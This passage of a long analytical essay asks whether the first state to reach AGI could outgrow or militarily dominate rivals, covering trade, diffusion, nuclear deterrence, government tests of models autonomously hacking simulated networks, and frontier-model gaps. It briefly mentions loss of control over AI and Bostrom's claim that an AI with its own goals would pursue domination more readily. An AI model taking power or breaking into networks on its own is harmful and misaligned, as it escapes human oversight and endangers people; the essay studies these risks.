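| About 23 years (3% growth) | 1.5 times | 60% |
| 10 years | 2.6 times | 73% |
| 5 years | 7 times | 87% |
| 2 years | 128 times | Over 99% |

Forethought works out the case in the last row, with seven doublings in 14 years. A very large gap therefore requires growth far faster than any on record. Davidson thinks output might eventually double in weeks.

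One obstacle the essay considers is trade, because a country that trades grows with its partners. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the rest of the world traded without it, the rest would be the larger economy and would outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks an AI lead might achieve this, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States nearly three quarters of world output. For China the ratio would go from 1:4 to 8:4, or two thirds. The comparison is generous, since Britain started from a very small share and still produced less than half of world output after the rise. A bloc is an easier case, because the United States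 and its allies already produce more than half.

No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on machines and skills from many places, and Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut a country's output to a third of its previous level. But an economy that doubled every year would make up that loss in about 19 months, and some governments might accept a temporary loss for lasting dominance.

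Davidson finds the argument from diffusion much harder to answer. A leader has to discover each technology, while a follower can buy the product, take it apart, hire people who know how it works, or train its own AI on the leader's outputs. Trade would spread the technology further. AGI supplies thinking, but most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American companies would earn the most by selling AI abroad. In his example, American AI teaches German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, and those robots then build the next generation there. A government that wanted to prevent this would have to stop its own companies from making many profitable sales.

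He tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to block diffusion. He thinks the most likely such effort would be for the United States and its allies to extend their controls on chip exports to authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power might also try to block diffusion.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) includes a model that helps to show how much copying it would take to stop a lead from growing. In the model, the follower does its own research and also closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month by copying the leader's methods. Suppose the leader's research gains two points a month more than the follower's, and copying closes 5% of the gap each month. The gap stops growing at 40 points, because copying then offsets the two points the leader gains. Copying can therefore limit the gap when the research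 advantage is constant, but if that advantage keeps growing, the gap does too, even while copying continues.

Copying might also slow down. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks would become rare once AI did the research, because no human employees would know the secrets and no spies could join the team. On this view, even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a large enough head start and nobody attacked or embargoed it. The argument works best for research inside a data centre, since secrecy would do little to stop rivals from copying a robot or a chip once it had been sold.

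As in AI research, a ceiling on technology would eventually let the follower catch up. Forethought suggests that the leader could still keep its economic lead by using its temporary advantage to take unowned resources, especially in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90% of world output took 90% of the sun's energy, it would keep its share of output after the technology gap had closed.

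Davidson considers it unlikely, though not absurd, that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. He imagines a company with $1 trillion of robots and factories and a temporary monopoly on the best AI, in a world with about $400 trillion of physical capital. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would exceed the rest of the world's in nine months. Davidson estimates that capital would double yearly just after AGI. At that rate, the company would need almost nine years, and would have to keep its monopoly for that long.

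### Invention and adoption in past revolutions

The White House Council of Economic Advisers also draws on the Industrial Revolution in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026). It notes that economies had grown at similarly slow rates for centuries until the industrialising countries pulled away, and says that some countries now clearly lead in AI investment, performance and adoption.

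The political scientist Jeffrey Ding draws a different lesson from the same history in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the countries that gained most from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, were the ones that used them most widely, and often not the ones that led in invention. The gains took decades to arrive. In the late nineteenth century Germany had the most celebrated chemical industry, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its economy. In the 1980s Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics, but computers spread faster and further among American businesses. Ding attributes such differences largely to training. Britain's mechanics' institutes, for example, gave evening lectures that helped produce many ordinary engineers. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*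 (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses the evidence and includes Ding's response.

Ding uses "diffusion" to mean adoption within a country, whereas Davidson is concerned with copying between countries. Copying between countries erodes a lead, while quick adoption at home strengthens it. Ding's cases show that the country with the best technology may not end up ahead, but they do not show that leads always fade. The United States held its lead for generations.

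Sytsma's equations allow for this. In them, a country 50% ahead in technology and a third behind in deployment has no income lead. But in his simulations the leader never starts behind in anything, because he drew every initial advantage from values of zero or more. The simulations therefore leave out the kind of rivalry that Ding found most instructive.

The reviewers doubt how much we can learn about the future from this history. Daniel Drezner objects that analysts can recognise a general-purpose technology only in hindsight. Ding replies that researchers can spot likely candidates early from the range of patents that mention them. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI is a special case, because it replaces workers and could spread by copying itself. Ding does not address that question in the response, although it is the most important one for AGI. If a shortage of trained engineers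 slowed earlier technologies, AI that can do an engineer's work would remove much of the delay.

Some of the delay would remain, because firms and armies also have to reorganise. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from his ChinAI newsletter, Ding suggests that AI might not affect national power for ten years or more. Programming offers some evidence for both sides, since AI took it over quickly at Anthropic but much more slowly at most other businesses.

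AI that spreads by copying itself could also help a follower. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates the American and Chinese economies at several stages of automation. As long as AI assists human workers, the United States keeps its lead in output because it has better computing infrastructure and more mature business software. Once AI agents produce things on their own, output depends mainly on how many agents a country runs and how capable they are. China could then narrow the gap or overtake the United States, but only if it had enough chips to run its agents.

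David Kang, another reviewer, argues that size matters more than adoption. China has four times as many people as the United States, so it could match the American economy with a quarter of the income per head. Ding answers that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that China's economy is about 65% the size of America's, a smaller share than Japan's reached at its peak. On these figures, the United States already has about six times China's income per head, which is more than the fivefold gap at which Sytsma's countermeasures begin, yet China is still a formidable rival. A gap in income per head can therefore overstate a leader's power over a much more populous country, at least while people still do most of the work.

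## Would being first give a state military dominance?

Wealth alone does not let one country command another. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage over Russia on any matter that Russia would risk nuclear war for. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave this example in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Under premise A5, AGI would remove such limits. The military version of this premise depends on how quickly the leading state could turn ideas into working weapons and whether those weapons could defeat a nuclear deterrent.

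### From a technical lead to domination

Bostrom argues that if the transition to superintelligence is fast enough, one project will complete it before its rivals have begun, and so gain a decisive strategic advantage. Its AI would be far better than any person or organisation at several kinds of work that produce power, including weapons research, hacking, strategy and persuasion. Each of these would help with the others, since the project could run more research on hacked computers and use that research to find better ways to hack. It could then stop its rivals from ever developing superintelligence.

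*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that being first to artificial superintelligence (ASI) matters only because of the lead it gives. If the United States got there a week before China, it would not automatically become dominant, and China would probably keep its standing if its AI always remained nearly as good. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* gives a military threshold: a state has a decisive strategic advantage if it can disable all other nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

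Aschenbrenner thinks a state that led in superintelligence would cross that threshold. In Situational Awareness, he imagines billions of automated scientists working on weapons day and night, making a century of military progress in less than ten years. At that pace, an army would go from horses and trenches to modern tanks in a couple of years, and to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years after that.

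In Aschenbrenner's main scenario, a century of research happens in a decade, which is ten times the old pace. A two-year lead would then be worth 20 years of weapons research at the old pace, and a six-month lead would be worth only five. For a six-month lead to be worth 20 years, research would have to run at 40 times the old pace. A lead of mere months could therefore be decisive, as Aschenbrenner suggests, only if research sped up much more than in his main scenario, or if a single early breakthrough mattered more than the average pace.

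### The Gulf War as a model

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War as an example of what a 20-year technological lead is worth. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, roughly matched the American-led coalition in troops and tanks, and had plenty of time to dig in. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the victory to guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights, none of which was beyond Iraqi understanding.

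Technology only partly explains the coalition's lopsided victory over Iraq. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that the new weapons were so decisive because skilled coalition crews used them against an army that made serious mistakes, such as preparing its positions badly. Most of the coalition's equipment had also been in service for years. The coalition spent more than five months moving forces to the region, and bombed Iraq for over five weeks before the ground attack.

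The victory also fell short of domination, even though Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition stopped after it had freed Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another twelve years. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* similarly argues that an AGI "wonder weapon" would give its owner a significant advantage but leave in place several of the constraints that keep powerful states from turning force into the political results they want.

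### From an idea to a fielded weapon

Even if an AI designs a superb drone swarm, people still have to turn the design into a usable weapon. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon writes that somebody has to build factories and work out production methods. The armed forces then have to fit the weapon into their operations, which takes thousands more decisions by people who disagree about costs and hold information that others lack. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet, Makanju and colleagues for their OpenAI study, *AI and International Security* (2026), that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on this process of assimilation.

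Even urgent projects have taken years. The Manhattan Project had priority for American money and talent, yet it took almost three years from its start in 1942 to test the first atomic bomb. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber factory in the spring of 1941 and reached a rate of one aircraft an hour in 1944. The process is slower in peacetime. The United States chose the builder of the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron was ready in 2015.

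Suppose a new weapon takes ten years to develop and field, three for research and design and seven for prototypes, tests, factories and training. If AI makes only the research and design ten times as fast, the total falls to 7.3 years. If the leader also halves the time for the physical steps, it falls to 3.8. Until the weapon is ready, soldiers on both sides would still be using equipment from before AGI, even if one side's laboratories were far ahead.

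The leader stays ahead despite this delay. A follower who designs the same weapon a year later, and builds it at the same speed, also deploys it a year later. But the follower gets warning, because factories, test flights and satellite launches are hard to hide, and years of construction give it time to copy the design or prepare a countermeasure.

Aschenbrenner argues that AGI would solve robotics, and that robot factories would multiply until the leader had millions of interceptors and billions of drones. That would greatly shorten the physical steps, but people would still have to build the first factories with existing machines. Some kinds of power need no factories. Pruet and colleagues describe a contest of planning in which one side's AI reliably plans more moves ahead than the other's. Once it can plan past the point where an attractive move turns bad, its owner can set traps that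 the opponent cannot recognise, so a modest advantage in computing could suddenly open new options. Cyberattack is the other obvious example, and there are recent measurements of it.

### Cyber power

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, without human help in every run they completed (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The network has strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). No model had completed AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network until April of that year.

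AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Real targets remain harder. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in tests on actual software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the most difficult class.

A state with such a tool could steal, spy and disrupt at very low cost. Shutting down a rival's armed forces is a much larger task, because military networks have defenders and the most important ones have no connection to the internet. Fearon accepts that a state could gain a great deal on the battlefield, at least briefly, if it alone could disable its enemy's communications and sensors while finding every intrusion into its own. But if both sides have good cyberweapons, he expects that neither could trust its own systems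 enough to start a complicated operation.

It is also unclear how long one side would have such a tool to itself. In 2025 AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in cyber skills. The gap had narrowed by early 2026, though AISI cautioned that the narrowing did not predict whether open models would match the large gains that came afterwards.

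### Why a nuclear deterrent is hard to defeat

Nuclear deterrence depends on the second strike, a state's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy its attacker's cities. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who joined Winter-Levy in the interview, described three ways to take that ability away. An attacker could destroy all the victim's weapons at once, cut the communications its leaders use to order a launch, or shoot down whatever it fires back.

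Fearon uses North Korea to show how well the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons protects a state. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. He compares conflict since then to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger one. If he is right, the leading state could not march into a nuclear rival's capital even if AGI made its economy grow enormously.

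Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and they are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but the other side can jam those sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites Tom Stefanick's conclusion that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least 20 more years.

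The attacker also has to find every submarine. Suppose a rival has ten at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is only about 60%. At 99% each, it is about 90%, which leaves a one-in-ten chance that at least one escapes, carrying perhaps 200 warheads. The attacker would also have to destroy the silos, the bombers, and the trucks that carry missiles around Russia and China and hide under bridges and in tunnels.

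No leader could rehearse such an attack, and Fearon doubts that any AI could give a trustworthy probability of success for a one-off operation with thousands of uncertain steps. Cutting communications would only delay retaliation, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. A state that no longer trusted its missiles to get past missile defences could smuggle bombs into the enemy's country or hide them on the seabed. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because of American missile defences.

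Nuclear deterrence has limits. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and a leader in AI might overwhelm a country that has none and no ally willing to use them on its behalf. Fearon thinks the leader could also sometimes take territory that a nuclear rival values less than survival. He suggests that better targeting might help China in an attack on Taiwan, but he guesses that AGI would favour defenders overall, because attacking forces have to cross open ground.

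### How AI could erode deterrence

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the fullest technical case on the other side. It argues that cost is what makes a disarming strike difficult. An attacker must meet six requirements at the same time, and each is physically possible but has so far been too expensive. Pimpale argues that by the mid-2030s, AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper for the country that leads in AI.

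| What the attacker must do | What makes it hard now | What cheap engineering could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent a launch on warning | The victim can fire as soon as its sensors report an attack | Missiles on low paths that cover 2,000 km in ten minutes, and cyberattacks that confuse the sensors |
| Sink the submarines | The ocean hides them | Radar and laser satellites to spot them, and underwater drones to follow them |
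| Hit the mobile launchers | They move and hide | The same radar satellites |
| Destroy the silos | Each needs almost a direct hit | Faster and more precise missiles |
| Stop the surviving missiles | An interceptor costs more than a missile | Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit |
| Overcome the nuclear taboo | Fallout would kill tens of millions | Precise, low-yield warheads that might kill tens of thousands |

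The United States is already working on some of these. It plans to launch the first of a new set of radar satellites in 2028, and its Golden Dome programme includes interceptors in space.

Pimpale supports the cost claim with the accounts of the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly. Research and development takes 28–48% of their spending and administration another 21–22%, nearly all of it office work. The remaining 31–51% goes to making and launching the rockets. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold reduction, production costs would also have to fall by about 70–80%. Pimpale thinks they could fall a long way, because most of the price of many components pays for engineering and testing. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is facing, can cost over $100,000 and contain a few thousand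 dollars' worth of parts. A large saving is therefore plausible, but tenfold is near the optimistic end.

The calculation for missile defence also leaves out how many interceptors are within range. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the side building missiles has the advantage. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000, the advantage reverses. But at any moment, most interceptors in low orbit are too far from the launch site to help. If only one in twenty is close enough, stopping each extra missile requires $2 million of interceptors, and the follower can again add missiles for less than the leader spends to stop them.

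Both sides agree that a follower would respond. Fearon thinks decoys and new hiding places would be enough, even for a state without AGI. Pimpale expects a larger arsenal to work only in the short term, since each new silo might cost the follower more than it costs the leader to defeat it. Much depends on how quickly the leader moves. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030, producing a century of progress by 2040. The United States would not yet have deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class submarines, and detection would already be fifty years ahead of what was expected at the end of that submarine's life. Lalwani accepts that a very fast takeoff could change the conclusion about deterrence.

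American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* reports that two leading scholars warned in 2006 that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending, and repeated the warning 17 years later. No state tried a disarming strike in that time, but this shows only that no leader thought the odds of success were good enough.

Even if deterrence holds, it could become more dangerous. A state that fears its missiles could be destroyed may decide to fire them at the first warning, which leaves little time to discover a false alarm. It may also sabotage the leading state's AI projects. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) warns that handing part of the launch decision to AI to save time adds opacity and algorithmic bias.

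### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–49

From August 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. This is the one close historical test of what a state gains from being the only one with a revolutionary weapon. The United States also had the world's largest economy and an air force that could reach Soviet cities from foreign bases, while its rival, the Soviet Union, had just lost more than 20 million people in World War II.

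The American nuclear monopoly helped end the war with Japan, although historians disagree about how much the bombs contributed. It also let the United States bring most of its soldiers home while the Soviet army stayed in central Europe. The bomb may have kept that army from advancing further, but nobody can show that Stalin intended it to advance.

The American monopoly on atomic bombs did not get the Soviet Union out of eastern Europe or prevent the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority and eventually required America to give up its bombs. The Soviet Union refused. Two years later Stalin blockaded West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a signal, but these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. An airlift of food and coal defeated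 the blockade.

These failures happened partly because the United States invented the atomic bomb long before it had many of them. It owned about a dozen in mid-1947 and about fifty a year later. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40% but would not by itself make the country surrender.

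The American nuclear monopoly ended sooner than Washington expected. American intelligence thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. It was a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb and relied on designs from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied at Los Alamos. Strategists had already begun to think about a world with two nuclear powers. The Modern War Institute quotes Bernard Brodie, who wrote in 1946 that from then on the military establishment's "chief purpose must be to avert" wars.

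Bostrom discusses these years as a case in which a state might have turned a technological lead into world domination but did not try. People may hold back because they are unsure of success, or because a government cannot keep enough of its members behind the plan. He expects an AI with goals of its own to hesitate less. The Harmon report suggests a simpler explanation, that the United States had no decisive advantage to use.

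The comparison with the American nuclear monopoly probably understates what AGI could do, because AGI would speed up the design of its successors and the building of factories for them, which an atomic bomb cannot do. It also understates the obstacles, because a leader in AGI would face rivals who already have thousands of nuclear weapons. The episode counts against part of Aschenbrenner's plan too. He wants the United States to win first and then offer its rivals peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits, as he says it did with nuclear technology. But the offer it made during its monopoly failed, and most countries accepted that kind of bargain only with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, when five states had the bomb.

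### From capability to power

Two think-tank studies from 2026 examine the steps between having AGI and gaining from it. In *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 2026), the Center for a New American Security takes the arrival of AGI as given and identifies five ways in which it could shift the balance between the United States and China:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity;
- influence over the global information environment;
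- new military capabilities;
- large-scale misalignment, or loss of control over the AI;
- political effects that follow from the other changes.

AGI could weaken the country that reaches it first. The first country to run a system that escapes control is likely to be its first victim, and a government facing mass unemployment may have little attention left for foreign rivals. Trade can spread the growth to other countries, and a new weapon can arrive too late or meet a countermeasure. CNAS adds that AGI produces power only if it is good at the particular task that matters and does it more cheaply than the alternatives. CNAS also advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first, which makes sense only if the first country's lead could be overcome.

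In *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Andrew Lohn argues that a state seeking an advantage from AI can fail at several stages. It must develop better AI, deploy it, and then gain a specific competitive advantage from it. The AI's effect may be decisive, substantial, negligible or even harmful. An AI that doubles the number of submarines a navy can find gives it a substantial advantage in ordinary naval war but almost none in a disarming strike, which fails if even one submarine is missed. Lohn expects AI to be decisive in some cases, but he thinks bottlenecks outside AI and the efforts of adversaries will limit their number, and that a lead in AI may be too small and brief to produce many.

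Even a state with a decisive advantage needs what Lohn calls a theory of victory, an account of how the advantage will lead to the desired result despite everything the adversary does. CSET distinguishes six kinds, including cooperation, in which a state seeks gains that both sides can share; dominance, in which the stronger side imposes its will; and denial, in which it stops the other from reaching its goals. The United States has relied mainly on dominance, along with denial through export controls. Against a nuclear power, denial requires much less than dominance, since a state can keep chips from a rival without being able to disarm it.

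In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, and Jim Mitre of RAND argue that the United States and China are in five AI races rather than one. The first four are to build the best models, to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies, to bring it into the economy, and to supply the chips, data centres and standards that other countries use. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which they say both sides should try to avoid. They think that being first to AGI may not prove decisive as advanced models become easier to obtain, and that victory will go to whoever uses them best.

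On their account, a country could lead in AI models but trail in everything needed to turn them into military power. American security agencies lack early access to the newest models and buy technology slowly, while China can direct civilian companies to serve its military and leads the world in installing industrial robots. Fearon similarly thinks AGI's largest military effect may come from learning to use it to produce weapons far more efficiently. That would favour the side with better factories and organisation, which need not be the side that built AGI first.

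## How far ahead are the leaders now?

The race to build the best model is the easiest of these to measure, because testers can give every released model the same questions. In the second half of 2026, the two leading American companies were within weeks of each other, and the best Chinese models were roughly four to six months behind them. Open-weight models trailed by a similar margin, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

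### Turning scores into months

METR measured Anthropic's progress with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, which publishes the index, sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Older kinds of model had improved by 6 points a year. At the newer pace, the best score rises by one point about every 26 days.

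The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and it scored 157.3. That falls between two American records, 156.2 by GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February and 158.6 by GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March. Kimi K3 was therefore 5.3 months behind the weaker model and 4.4 months behind the stronger one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that the first figure is too high and the second too low, and recommends fitting smooth lines through the scores and comparing those. The trend line for the record reached 157.3 around 10 February, which makes the gap 5.1 months. The uncertainty in the score matters more than the choice of method, because Epoch AI's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which corresponds to a gap of three to seven months.

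News reports often give the gap between American and Chinese models as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a figure of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October. These percentages depend on where the scale starts, so a small one doesn't necessarily mean near equality. On the Epoch index, Kimi K3 scores about 3% below Claude Fable 5, the best American model at the time, and that difference corresponds to a gap of more than four months. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores only 22% below Claude Fable 5.

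### How long each lead has lasted

The table shows which company had the highest score on the index, from GPT-4 until Epoch AI took its data on 1 September 2026.

| Company in the lead | Model that took the lead | Date | Time in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 352 days |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 40 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 72 days |
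| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 84 days |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | September 2024 | 200 days |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 16 days |
| OpenAI | o3 | April 2025 | 216 days |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 23 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 180 days |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Still ahead on 1 September |

OpenAI led for 86% of the time before Claude Fable 5, but it lost the lead five times. Its first lead was the longest. Several of the lead changes are uncertain because the margins were so small. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points and Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8, both well within the margin of error. For much of this period, two or three companies were nearly tied.

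The leading companies' leads have not grown longer, which suggests that being ahead has not helped a company pull away. This is weak evidence about the future, because AI has done a large share of AI research only since about late 2025.

The table below compares each company's best model released by mid-August 2026. The last column converts points to months at 14 points a year.

| Company | Best model | Score | Months behind |
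|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Mistral (France) | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 17 |

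Google's place in this table partly reflects timing, because a company looks furthest behind just before its next big release. Since February, Google had released only its smaller "Flash" and "Flash-Lite" models and an open-weight one, and its Gemini 4 models came out in the autumn.

In November, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 on its own index and Meta's Muse Wonder at 44. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second. The firm sometimes replaces its tests, so the 21-point gap between Anthropic and Meta doesn't correspond to a fixed number of months.

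### Chinese and open-weight models

Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models were on average seven months behind American ones, by Epoch AI's count. The gap ranged from four to 14 months and was widest in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

Since then the gap has tended to shrink. Chinese models took 9.4 months to match OpenAI's o3, 8 months to match GPT-5 and 6 months to match Gemini 3 Pro. But by mid-August 2026, none had matched GPT-5.4 Pro, which was more than five months old.

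The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, gets broadly similar results from its own tests. In April 2026, CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December, a gap of six months. The Epoch trend line puts GLM-5.2 almost nine months behind, so careful evaluators can differ by about three months.

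Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in the text ranking of Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, and suggested that America's lead might have collapsed. The Epoch scores support a milder conclusion, because Kimi K3 was level with Opus 4.8, which was not the best American model. The gap could also widen again. In November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned that it might reach nine months because of export controls, China's still-developing chips and a crackdown on distillation.

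Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the leading models by an average of four months between January and May 2026, slightly more than the three months it had found for 2023 to 2025. The four-month estimate relies on a test that is generous to open models. For each day, the analysts matched the best open model with the most recent record-holder that was not clearly better, allowing for uncertainty in both scores. When they required the open model to have the higher score, the gap rose to six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the current pace.

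In computer hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open models four to seven months behind the frontier in July 2026. By December, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an open model from October could match a closed model from June on three new simulated networks, so the gap had broadly held. But neither model completed AISI's hardest simulation, and GPT-6 Astra had already broken into Zero Energy.

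### Where tests mislead

Developers can prepare a model for well-known public tests, which makes it look closer to the frontier than it is. GLM-5.2 solved 75% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of repairing software, compared with 81% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but on PortBench it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

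Easy tests also hide differences between models, because all the good ones score near the top. On a set of high-school competition problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%.

An average can also hide a large weakness. In July the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never completed the hardest step, taking control of the target machine, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). A state that wanted AI for cyberattacks would care far more about this gap than about the general index.

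Other features of testing exaggerate the gap. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. The two governments also tested American models with some safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers get less help with hacking from those models than the testers did. Open models are often cheaper to run. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $15 per task and GLM-5.2 about $6, so the same budget buys more attempts with the weaker model.

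### How followers catch up

Much of what a follower needs is public. OpenAI kept the training method of its first reasoning models secret, but DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, four months later and published its method. R1 outscored OpenAI's o1-preview, though not the full o1. Even when a breakthrough's details stay secret, rivals learn that it is possible and worth spending money on.

Researchers also take their knowledge with them when they change employers. In the summer of 2025 Meta hired a group from OpenAI and made one of them, Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of its new AI laboratory. Meta's best model was about ten months behind the record in April 2025 and about five months behind a year later. Meta was also spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres, so the new staff explain only part of the gain.

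Distillation has caused the most diplomatic trouble. To distill a stronger model, a follower sends it a very large number of questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. This saves much of the trial and error that went into the original, but it requires access to the stronger model and works best on the kinds of question the follower asked.

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in talks in July, Reuters reported in November. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason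 the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had separately accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3's weak hacking results support this, since a distilled model would be strong only in areas where its makers had sampled the original. That is possible, but Moonshot may instead have put less effort into training its model to hack. Models trained after the crackdown will provide a better test. If Moonshot's progress came mainly from distillation, the gap should widen in 2027.

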